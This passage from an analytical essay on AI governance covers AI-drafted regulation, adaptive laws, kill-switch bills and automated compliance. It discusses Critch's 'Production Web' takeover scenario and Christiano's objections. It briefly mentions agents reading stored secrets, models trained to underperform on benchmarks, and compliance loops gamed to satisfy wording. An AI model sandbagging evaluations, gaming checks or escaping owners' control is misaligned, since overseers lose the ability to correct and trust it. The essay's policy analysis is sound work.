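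The AI Act gives him some good evidence. Lawmakers had to rework it for a technology that appeared during the negotiations, then postponed many of its main duties before they applied. His warning about companies also gets some support from a draft bill to regulate the most capable models, which Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, a federal judge would decide whether the government could block a model. The danger would have to be both imminent and large, meaning either over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

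Italy's order is even better evidence. The Garante applied the GDPR, which never mentions chatbots, to ChatGPT within four months of its release, while the specialised law was still being negotiated. The order only partly supports Dickinson, though, because the GDPR is a regulation of 99 articles enforced by dedicated regulators, whereas he trusts general principles that judges develop over time. The GDPR was also useful because the complaint concerned personal data. It would have given the Garante little basis to act on a model that could find flaws in operating systems.

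The Fable 5 order shows how a general law can go wrong. Congress wrote the 2018 export statute in broad terms, and officials applied it to a product it may not cover. They were able to act under the statute in three days, but it contains no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Dickinson would presumably object to this use of it too, since he wants courts to adapt the law, and the episode was over before a court could do much.

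Courts also usually act only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. Compensation for a data leak or a lost job still helps three years later, and the prospect of paying it may make companies more careful. But compensation is useless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or receive it. General duties also do little to keep officials informed. Negligence law, for example, doesn't require a developer to tell a regulator about agents misbehaving on its own network if nobody has been hurt. The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 because the AI Act, despite its delays, had given it the right to do so.

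## Ways to make rule-making faster

Dickinson wants legislators to change the law rarely, but some governments want to change it much more often, and at least two plan to use AI to do so. These plans are relevant to premise 2, that institutions are slow, because AI might remove whatever part of the delay comes from researching and writing documents.

### Two governments that draft with AI

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved an AI system that it said would speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to the Dubai Media Office. The figure covers research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, so a law that now takes ten months would take three at best. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* reports that the system would also regularly suggest updates to existing laws.

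A government white paper from January 2026 describes how officials would put all the country's statutes, regulations and court decisions into one machine-readable "digital twin" of the legal system. Software would then look for gaps and conflicts, draft new laws within limits that people set, and track each law's effects against chosen measures. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, an authorised person would remain in charge at every critical point. The government also ranks coherence and clarity above speed, which is a more modest promise than the 70%. The law firm describes the scheme as a vision and names no law that the system has produced.

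Any time saved in the UAE may not carry over to other countries. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half the members of its Federal National Council, which mainly gives advice. In the EU, Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, could each have blocked the AI Act, and a drafting tool can't settle disagreements between them.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation plans to use a version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wants rules to go from idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days, while complex rules now take months or years to write.

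Department staff would check the text, and one employee who watched the demonstration expected the job to become proofreading. Gemini's sample looked like a notice of a proposed rule but apparently lacked the rule itself. Zerzan told colleagues that the department did not need perfect rules, or even very good ones, only "good enough". The department also has fewer people to catch mistakes, because it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. When ProPublica reported the plan, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it.

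### One rule from Congress to the showroom

An earlier rule from the same department shows roughly how much time a 20-minute draft could save. In November 2021 Congress ordered the department to require automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car by itself when a crash is imminent. The dates below come from the statute and notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

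| Stage | Ended | Days | What a drafting tool could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Congress's order to a published proposal | 13 June 2023 | 575 | The writing, but not the White House review |
| Public comment | 14 August 2023 | 62 | Nothing |
| From the end of comments to the final rule | 9 May 2024 | 269 | Sorting comments and drafting replies, but not legal review |
| Wait before the rule took effect | 8 July 2024 | 60 | Nothing |
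| Time for most carmakers to comply, as the 2024 rule set it | 1 September 2029 | 1,881 | Nothing |

If drafting took six months of the first 575 days and a tool had cut it to one day, the rule would have taken effect about 182 days sooner, after 784 days instead of 966. That is a saving of 19%, or 6% of the time until carmakers must comply. Even if AI had eliminated all the work before and after the comment period, 2,003 of the 2,847 days would remain.

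Carmakers got five years because they have to redesign and test their vehicles. Software companies can often comply much sooner, so faster drafting matters more for AI rules. If the compliance period were 180 days, as in CISA's patching deadlines for federal agencies, the same tool would cut the total time by 16%.

The comment stages might also get longer. Agencies already use AI to categorise comments, according to ProPublica, but people can also use it to write them. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Zerzan described his plan as "flooding the zone". If the department does produce many more drafts, they will pile up with reviewers and lawyers, as software flaws found by AI have piled up with maintainers.

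The carmakers' trade association sued over the braking rule in January 2025, about six months after it took effect, arguing that available technology could not practicably meet it. Better drafting would not have prevented the lawsuit, because the dispute was about engineering. But careless drafting would give opponents more grounds to sue, because US courts can strike down a rule if the agency has not properly explained its reasoning.

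Still, the risk of losing in court is a weaker argument against fast drafting than it seems. If a court struck down the quickly drafted rule, the agency would need another 784 days to redo it. Judged only on time, the tool would still be worth using unless it raised the chance of the rule being struck down by more than about 23 percentage points, or 16 if the lawsuit took a year. A bad rule that stays in force is a greater worry. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, told ProPublica that going fast and breaking things here "means people are going to get hurt". An agency might do better to use the months it saves to look for loopholes in its draft.

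### Laws that adjust themselves

Legislatures can also pass laws now whose duties start or tighten as AI develops. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes this in *Adaptive AI Laws* and suggests several ways to do it.

A decision tree sets different responses for different outcomes. For example, a law might provide extra unemployment benefits and raise taxes on the rich if AI destroys many jobs, but improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if AI creates jobs. A trigger imposes a duty at a fixed point. For example, a law might ban training models on research into human weaknesses once models reach a certain benchmark score. A sliding scale tightens a duty gradually, for example by limiting AI companies' energy use according to the economy's progress towards renewable sources.

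Developers would know the rules in advance, and politicians who disagree about where AI is heading could pass a law that imposes few immediate duties. Skladany points out that several AI companies have already promised to add a safeguard if a model gains a certain ability. But they face no penalty for breaking those promises, and other companies aren't bound by them.

A law that takes effect when a set trigger is met is a pre-set response, like a trading halt. It saves time on deciding what to do but not on detecting the problem, and the effects of AI are much harder to measure than a share price. If the trigger is the overall unemployment rate, an ordinary recession will set it off. If the trigger is unemployment caused by AI, officials may have to wait years for economists to agree on the number.

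The United States has used automatic triggers in unemployment insurance since 1970. A state pays benefits for up to 13 more weeks when its unemployment is both high and well above the level of the previous two years. By late 2010 unemployment had been high for so long that many states were about to fail the second test, which would have stopped the extra payments while jobs were still scarce. Congress had to amend the law to let states also compare current unemployment with the level three years earlier, because the original triggers could adjust to a sudden recession but not to a long one.

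Developers could also game a trigger based on what models can do, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the export limits. An AI company could train a model to do badly on the chosen benchmark, or keep its best model for internal use, where no regulator runs the test. With a decision tree, rule-makers also have to anticipate the branches. One written in April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, would probably have had no branch for ChatGPT. A sliding scale tied to a broad measure requires less foresight, so it is the more promising of Skladany's devices for general-purpose models.

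### Deadlines with a default

Agencies often miss deadlines that legislators set, usually without consequences. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) wants a new US agency for AI to work under default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, cites the law on hazardous waste as a precedent.

Congress amended that law in 1984, after years of impatience with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1985 study by two environmental institutes found that the agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. The amendments required the EPA to set treatment standards for several groups of waste in turn. If any waste in the last groups still had no standard by 8 May 1990, nobody could dispose of it on land, a provision lawyers called a hammer. A complete ban would have been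 very costly for industry, so companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay had a reason to want the standards finished.

The agency signed the last large set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline. Two earlier groups of wastes had a milder default, which let companies keep using landfills if they certified that no practical treatment was available. The agency missed the deadlines for many of those wastes and left them until 1990. Only the harsh default seems to have worked, though the agency had also had more time by then.

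The hammer got the agency to finish the standards on time, but it couldn't ensure that they were sound or could be carried out. The agency postponed the ban for some wastes because the country lacked the plants to treat them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down part of the 1990 rule, partly because it let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk reports that the review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that the developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish on time. This default favours developers, because an agency with too few staff would approve models simply by missing the deadline. If missing the deadline blocked release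 instead, developers of harmless models would suffer from the delays. But for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, wrongly blocking a harmless one would do much less harm than letting a dangerous one through.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which Kornbluh attributes to Senator Mark Kelly, would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. It mentions no default rules that would apply if the agencies are late. Given the EPA's record before the hammer provisions, that is a serious omission, but Congress could easily fix it by writing cautious default safeguards into the statute and letting the agencies replace them with better-suited ones.

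### Powers to order a shutdown

Other American proposals from these months would let officials stop a model without writing a new rule. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to carry one out, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Broadband Breakfast adds that a company would have 15 days to report an incident and that defying an emergency order could cost it $20 million a day.

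In November, Lieu was pressing Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. The bill would require the department to issue its rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, less than a tenth of the time the braking rule needed to take effect. The department would probably have to shorten or skip public comment to meet that deadline.

California is considering a similar power. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The agencies met the deadline. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes letting officials stop a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns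 of dangerous AI models*. An order to stop a model would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

These conditions address several complaints about the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5. But they are only recommendations until California's legislature turns them into law.

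Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, a judge would instead decide before a halt takes effect. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The public would bear the risk while the judge considers the evidence, whereas under California's plan the developer and its customers bear the harm from an official's mistake until a court corrects it. A judge can rule within a day in an emergency, so the difference may be small if the department already has its evidence. It may be large if the department has to persuade a judge with no technical background that a model is about to do harm.

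Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that a shutdown power would work in time. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against intrusions, and that companies might do no more than the official minimum. Events on 19 July support his first point. OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets before the company's staff had acted, and no official knew about it.

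CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes California's version of a shutdown order as a power for cases where a company refuses to contain its system. California also recommends requiring companies to demonstrate a working switch, which could help sooner because their staff would have a tested way to stop the system themselves.

Several of the proposals would also help officials learn of a danger. California's report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Kelly's framework would station federal examiners inside the companies with the most advanced models. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Kornbluh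 reports that it would have government-assigned testers check models before release or before broad use inside the company. The inclusion of internal use matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

California's report also recommends a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning recursive self-improvement.

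All of these fast procedures first require a statute passed in the ordinary, slow way. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to reach a final vote, but that it would be hard to find the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto of a strong bill. He sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and kill switches might attract that many votes.

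### Systems that adjust to a new rule by themselves

However quickly a rule is written, it has no effect until companies comply with it. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that software should handle compliance, because AI systems change too often for human inspectors to keep up. They cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost.

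The design uses two programs, the Inspector and the Mechanic. The Inspector compares up-to-date information about the system with the law. If it finds a violation, it sends the Mechanic a description of the fault and the provision that applies. The Mechanic repairs the fault, and the Inspector checks again. This repeats until the Inspector finds no violations, and starts again when the system or the law changes.

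Suppose a new rule requires chatbots to tell users at the start of every conversation that they are talking to a machine. The Inspector finds no such notice, the Mechanic adds a line to the chatbot's standing instructions, and the system complies within minutes. Fast adaptation of this kind helps the regulator. Complying with other rules would take longer. If a training dataset contains too many errors, the Mechanic has to correct the data and perhaps retrain the model, which is slow even if the Inspector finds the errors quickly.

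Nobody has built the complete loop. Marino and Lane set out design goals and describe a benchmark for measuring progress towards them. Some parts exist, including programs that check systems against legal requirements and methods for editing a trained model. Other parts do not work reliably yet. For example, an Inspector often has to trust what outside suppliers say about their data, and how to verify such claims without seeing the data is still an open research problem.

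The loop could fail as the patches in SocioHack did. A Mechanic that keeps trying until the Inspector approves could satisfy a rule's wording but miss its purpose, especially if one company runs both programs and pays for every repair. Marino and Lane mention that a regulator or independent auditor could run the Inspector, but it might then have too little access to the system to identify exactly what needs fixing. Automated checking also suits precise rules, such as a requirement to show a notice on the screen, better than standards such as "adequate" safeguards, which require judgment.

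Marino and Lane want the Mechanic's repairs to take effect without a person testing them, because waiting for human testing would lose much of the speed. But a badly written rule would then change every system it covers within minutes. Today a company's lawyers may notice that a new rule makes no sense and call the agency before anyone alters the product. A regulator could keep some of that protection by applying each new rule to a few systems for a week before extending it to the rest. That delay would be short compared with the 966 days it took to bring the braking rule into force.

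## Companies run by AI that outpace their regulators

Marino and Lane's proposed software for making AI systems comply with new rules is useful only while regulators can inspect companies and make them obey. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a future in which governments can no longer do either and humanity eventually dies out, although nobody intended it. Critch calls the companies responsible the Production Web.

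Critch presents this as a story with several versions, not as a forecast. In the discussion that followed, he estimated at least a 10% chance that rival societies would gradually give up control of their technology this century until people died out. The story depends on all four premises of the argument for catastrophe, so it is worth testing step by step.

### How the Production Web takes control

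Competing software companies sell an assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle some conflicts between colleagues. Firms that keep human managers lose business to firms that don't, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities then begin to trade with one another. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything, and soon the group needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

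The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are now too slow for them. Auditors can no longer trace the payments that would have revealed what the companies were doing. Meanwhile, goods become very cheap, which protects the companies in court because antitrust rulings depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off.

By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply much of what people need, so nobody can stop the companies. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

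Each of the later steps blocks a different part of a government's response. Officials can't detect the problem without payment records, and they can't build a legal case while consumers seem to benefit. Once the public depends on the companies, officials can't act without hurting the people they want to protect.

### Testing the steps

AI does not yet manage companies alone. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not fully do any job that existed in 2022, not even a translator's.

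Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives a reason in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he gave to AI researchers in July. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability, which includes getting the same result on repeated attempts and recognising failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling tasks where mistakes are costly. An AI chief executive would need all three. Reliability may improve, however, and Critch sets his story at an unspecified date.

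The story also assumes that less efficient firms quickly lose. A later reader who admired the post found this unconvincing, since big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation.

Becoming self-sufficient would be much harder for the companies. They would have to make their own chips, spare parts and electricity, and a single missing component would keep them dependent on human suppliers. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* similarly argues that AI would have to transform every essential sector of the economy.

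The switch to digital currencies hinders auditors less than the story suggests, because many such currencies record every transaction on a public ledger and so can leave more evidence than cash does. Governments can also require companies to report their accounts and pay their taxes in the national currency. Officials might still find the records too complicated to interpret on their own, but they could use AI to help.

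Other laws apply besides antitrust law. For example, a company that drains a river can break water law, and nobody has to prove that prices rose.

Public dependence on automated companies is the most plausible step, because it needs no new technology. Italians managed without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 but could not have gone that long without electricity. If automated companies ran the power stations, an order to stop them would hurt the public immediately, and a minister would hesitate to sign it even with clear legal authority. Governments rescued large banks in 2008 for much the same reason.

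Dependence alone doesn't make the harm permanent, because a government can take over a company without closing it. Officials could seize a power station, replace its management and keep the electricity on. That would fail only if the companies could resist by force or nobody else knew how to run the equipment. Critch assumes the facilities are well defended, but building those defences would take time and give officials a chance to notice.

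### When governments respond and still fail

In Critch's third version of the story, governments do more. Some banks automate to keep up with the companies, which then have less reason to abandon them. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society.

Then some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

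An invented example shows why faster regulators wouldn't help. Two countries each choose strict or loose rules, and the numbers represent how well off each country ends up.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 13 |
| A is loose | A 13, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

Country A does better by loosening its rules whatever country B does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if B is strict, and 7 instead of 5 if B is loose. B has the same incentives, so both countries end up with 7 although both would prefer 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and legislatures that worked ten times as fast would only reach the bad result sooner.

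Critch writes about what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each part. He asks readers not to focus on how fast the technology develops. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. A member who gets distracted soon catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, correcting or closing one automated company would achieve little if its competitors took over its business.

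Some real decisions show this pressure. Fear of falling behind the United States and China was one reason the EU postponed parts of the AI Act, and Representative Guthrie opposes an American slowdown because he expects China to carry on. But the dilemma depends on the numbers in the table. If loose rules led to accidents, or if customers preferred products from strict countries, a country that loosened its rules alone might get less than 10, and then it would have no reason to loosen them. Critch acknowledges research showing that competitors have sometimes raised their standards or settled in the middle.

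Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that the great powers would let this competition kill them. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, and they held an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. A handful of governments could therefore agree on limits, accept the sacrifice and still stay ahead of everyone else. He thought their motives would be closer to those that have prevented nuclear war than to those behind climate policy, because each leader would be trying to avoid his own imminent death.

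Shulman's argument depends on the leaders' own AI advisers warning them honestly, and on the danger being obvious while an agreement could still stop it. Critch has shown that a regulator that acts promptly can fail when companies can leave, but not that powerful governments would keep loosening their rules as evidence of mortal danger accumulated.

### Whether the companies would keep serving their owners

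An AI system is aligned with someone to the extent that it does what that person wants. Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that the story depends on an unstated assumption that the AI systems are not aligned with the companies' owners. He asked why a company would aim to maximise production if its AI managers were aligned with its shareholders.

Such a company could be fully automated and as efficient as any competitor. It would differ only in that its proceeds would go to its shareholders or to whatever they wanted. If drinking water ran short, its AI managers would work as hard at supplying the owners with water as they had at building factories. They would also have warned the board long before the shortage.

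Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that owners might give it up a little at a time. At first the board meets the AI chief executive regularly to check its decisions. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

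Christiano was not persuaded. He said that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while moving further from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. An aligned system would return control when the owners asked for it.

He also thought that competition punishes concern for people too weakly to explain the ending. Suppose that everyone else saves and reinvests 99% of their income, while one owner spends 5% on human needs and reinvests 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, this owner's wealth has grown by a factor of

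10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900.

The owner's share of the economy has fallen by about 31%. Christiano roughly estimated that it would fall by about half. Either way, the owner is still extremely rich and can keep paying for food and clean water. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but thought that owners who ignored human needs could gain a decisive advantage early on.

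Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the checks take. How a company organises them also matters. Suppose an automated company can close a deal every hour, but its board needs two days to review one. If the board reviews every deal in advance, the company closes one deal in the time a competitor closes 48. If it instead reviews a sample of deals afterwards, the company loses no time, but a few bad deals will go through. Automatic limits, like the one on total position that Knight Capital lacked, can stop the worst of those.

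Christiano's objection shows that competition and speed don't produce the catastrophe by themselves. The AI systems must also be misaligned, or the owners must lose the ability to correct them. Critch's reply plausibly explains how owners could lose that ability through decisions that each look sensible, but it doesn't show that all owners would. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models after an incident in September 2026 suggests that a company facing fierce competition will sometimes accept a delay.

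Regulators would still have plenty to do even if companies were perfectly aligned with their shareholders, because a company can serve its owners faithfully while poisoning people who own no shares. Another commenter added that companies pursue a high share price, which can differ from what is good for shareholders. For example, a shareholder in a chemical company may live downstream from its factory and be harmed by its pollution.

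### A century of technology in ten years

Critch's companies change the world over years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, considers what would happen if technological progress in general sped up tenfold. They ask readers to imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened by 1935.

If events from 1925 onward had unfolded ten times faster, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have begun in October 1926, and the United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who helped negotiate the real settlement, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled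 with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to outpace institutions because people can't think, talk or learn ten times faster, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. If everything had sped up equally, including people's thinking and conversations, history would have followed the same course in less time. They suggest a better comparison, in which a century's technology arrives at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

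By this measure, about 53 years' worth of technical change would have occurred in the 1,929 days between the AI Act's proposal and the first possible fines for developers of general-purpose models.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this acceleration more likely than not once AI can do nearly all the mental work of research, unless developers agree to slow down. They estimated in 2025 that a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the amount of research AI systems can do by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

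More research doesn't produce proportionally more progress, because easy discoveries come first and researchers duplicate one another's work. By one calculation that allows for this, a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. Even in the cautious scenario from the same analysis, it grows about ten million-fold in the decade after AI systems match human researchers.

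Thinking is only part of research, and drug trials and physics experiments take time however clever the researchers are. In reply to this objection, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the slowest field doesn't determine the average pace. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while particle physics moved slowly, and scientists could use simulations or plan each experiment far more carefully.

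This is a good answer about average progress, but regulators deal with particular fields. A software regulator might face a century of change in ten years while a medicines regulator notices little difference. Nor does it defend the Production Web scenario, since a self-sufficient group of companies would need progress in every industry it relied on, including the slow ones. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected rapid improvement.

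### The case that change will stay slow

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They expect a better AI model to have little economic effect until developers build useful products on it, people learn to use them, and organisations change how they work. Slides for a talk based on the essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage.

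Organisations are probably the slowest to adapt. When electric power arrived, factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and kept the belts and shafts that carried its power around the building. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* quotes the economist Paul David's explanation that it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. This comparison is weaker for a new company designed around AI, because it has no old factory to replace, but it would still have to deal with customers and suppliers that have old factories.

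Safety requirements slow the adoption of AI where it could do the most harm. Doctors, for example, have to consider malpractice claims, professional codes and the rules on medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that about 12% of American doctors in a 2024 survey had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

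Developers and customers also learn how a system fails by using it in real conditions, and they can extend it safely to harder tasks only as they gain experience. More computing power can't replace that experience. A hospital might let a model draft letters for a year before trusting it with prescriptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the limits on AI's power are mostly outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, institutions have much more time to adapt than the speed of software suggests. But some of these limits are slow institutions. A slow regulator delays a company that needs its permission first, as a drug maker does, but not one that may proceed until someone objects. Their argument is therefore strongest where the law requires prior approval, and much of the software industry needs no such approval.

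In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment, when people gain access to a new ability, from diffusion, when they use it in earnest. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI has removed one old delay, since people no longer wait years to afford a computer before trying a new tool, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

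In his 2026 talk, Narayanan says that organisations have barely begun to reorganise around AI, even in software development. He also says that a future with companies owned and run by AI would be dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He wants laws and politics to prevent it. His confidence that people will stay in control therefore depends partly on governments acting, so it can't be used to argue that they needn't act.

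Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Other replies criticize the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects can arrive gradually and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to eventually replace people in much of their work, which would be strange to call normal.

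Slow adoption gives institutions more time to respond, but they may not use it. In Critch's first three versions of the Production Web, governments have years to respond and still fail, first because the companies seem beneficial and later because people depend on them.

### Coding output and firms' use of AI

In software development, much of the speed gained from AI can be lost before it reaches the outside world. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

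Narayanan's account of the work explains much of this gap. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 1/3 and s = 2.8 (a 180% increase), the formula gives 1.27, or 27% more output, which is close to the 30% in the study. The match is partly luck, because 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding. By the same formula, even if AI wrote code instantly, output would rise by only 50% until something sped up the other two-thirds of the work.

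The share of American companies using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census figures cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half. The pace could easily change. The share is also a poor measure of how much companies rely on AI, because a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements may count the same as a bank that lets AI approve loans.

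A low average is also only slightly reassuring, because the Production Web could form without most companies. A few hundred large ones in energy, mining and manufacturing would matter far more than every restaurant in the country.

### Where outside limits are few

An AI-run company would outpace its regulators most easily where it needed little from anyone else.

| Activity | What the company could change within days | What would still slow it down |
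|---|---|---|
| Digital finance | Trading strategies, transfers | Exchanges' limits, banks' checks on customers |
| Software | Code on its own servers | Customers who must test and install updates |
| Persuasion | Messages and who receives them | Platforms' rules, people's distrust |
| Medicines | The choice of compounds to test | Clinical trials, often 10 to 15 years |
| Chips | Designs | Months of fabrication |
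| Construction | Plans and bids | Land, permits, machinery |

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This result casts doubt on the prediction but doesn't quite contradict it, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against a donor's interests.

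Critch's fastest version of the story begins when a company releases a digital currency and free software that negotiates deals. Other developers use the software to build organisations that trade without human managers. Some of these organisations run anonymous news sites and leak true information that weakens other companies' bargaining positions. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Governments are slow to oppose them because, unlike a pandemic, the changes appear to be good for people.

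The second half of the story, set in the physical world, is much harder to believe. By the end of the first year the organisations' robots are building 100,000 houses a day, and early in the second year each new factory takes about six hours to assemble. The houses would need land, water pipes and planning permission, and the factories would need chips, steel and electricity that other companies had already promised to their customers. Critch's organisations overcome some of the resistance by giving cars, yachts and houses to homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation. These gifts might win over the homeowners, but they wouldn't shorten physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

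## How quickly a response has to come

The governments in Critch's scenario have years to act and still fail, whereas in May 2010 CME's software paused trading after a fall lasting about half a second. Whether a response is fast enough therefore depends on how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it.

### The cases side by side

The table splits each response time into its parts. A dash means that the case offers no useful figure.

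| Case | Adaptation time | Detecting | Deciding and acting | Taking hold | Was the harm reversible? | Pre-set response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocioHack's simulated rules | One training round | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate | No real harm | No, a new patch each time |
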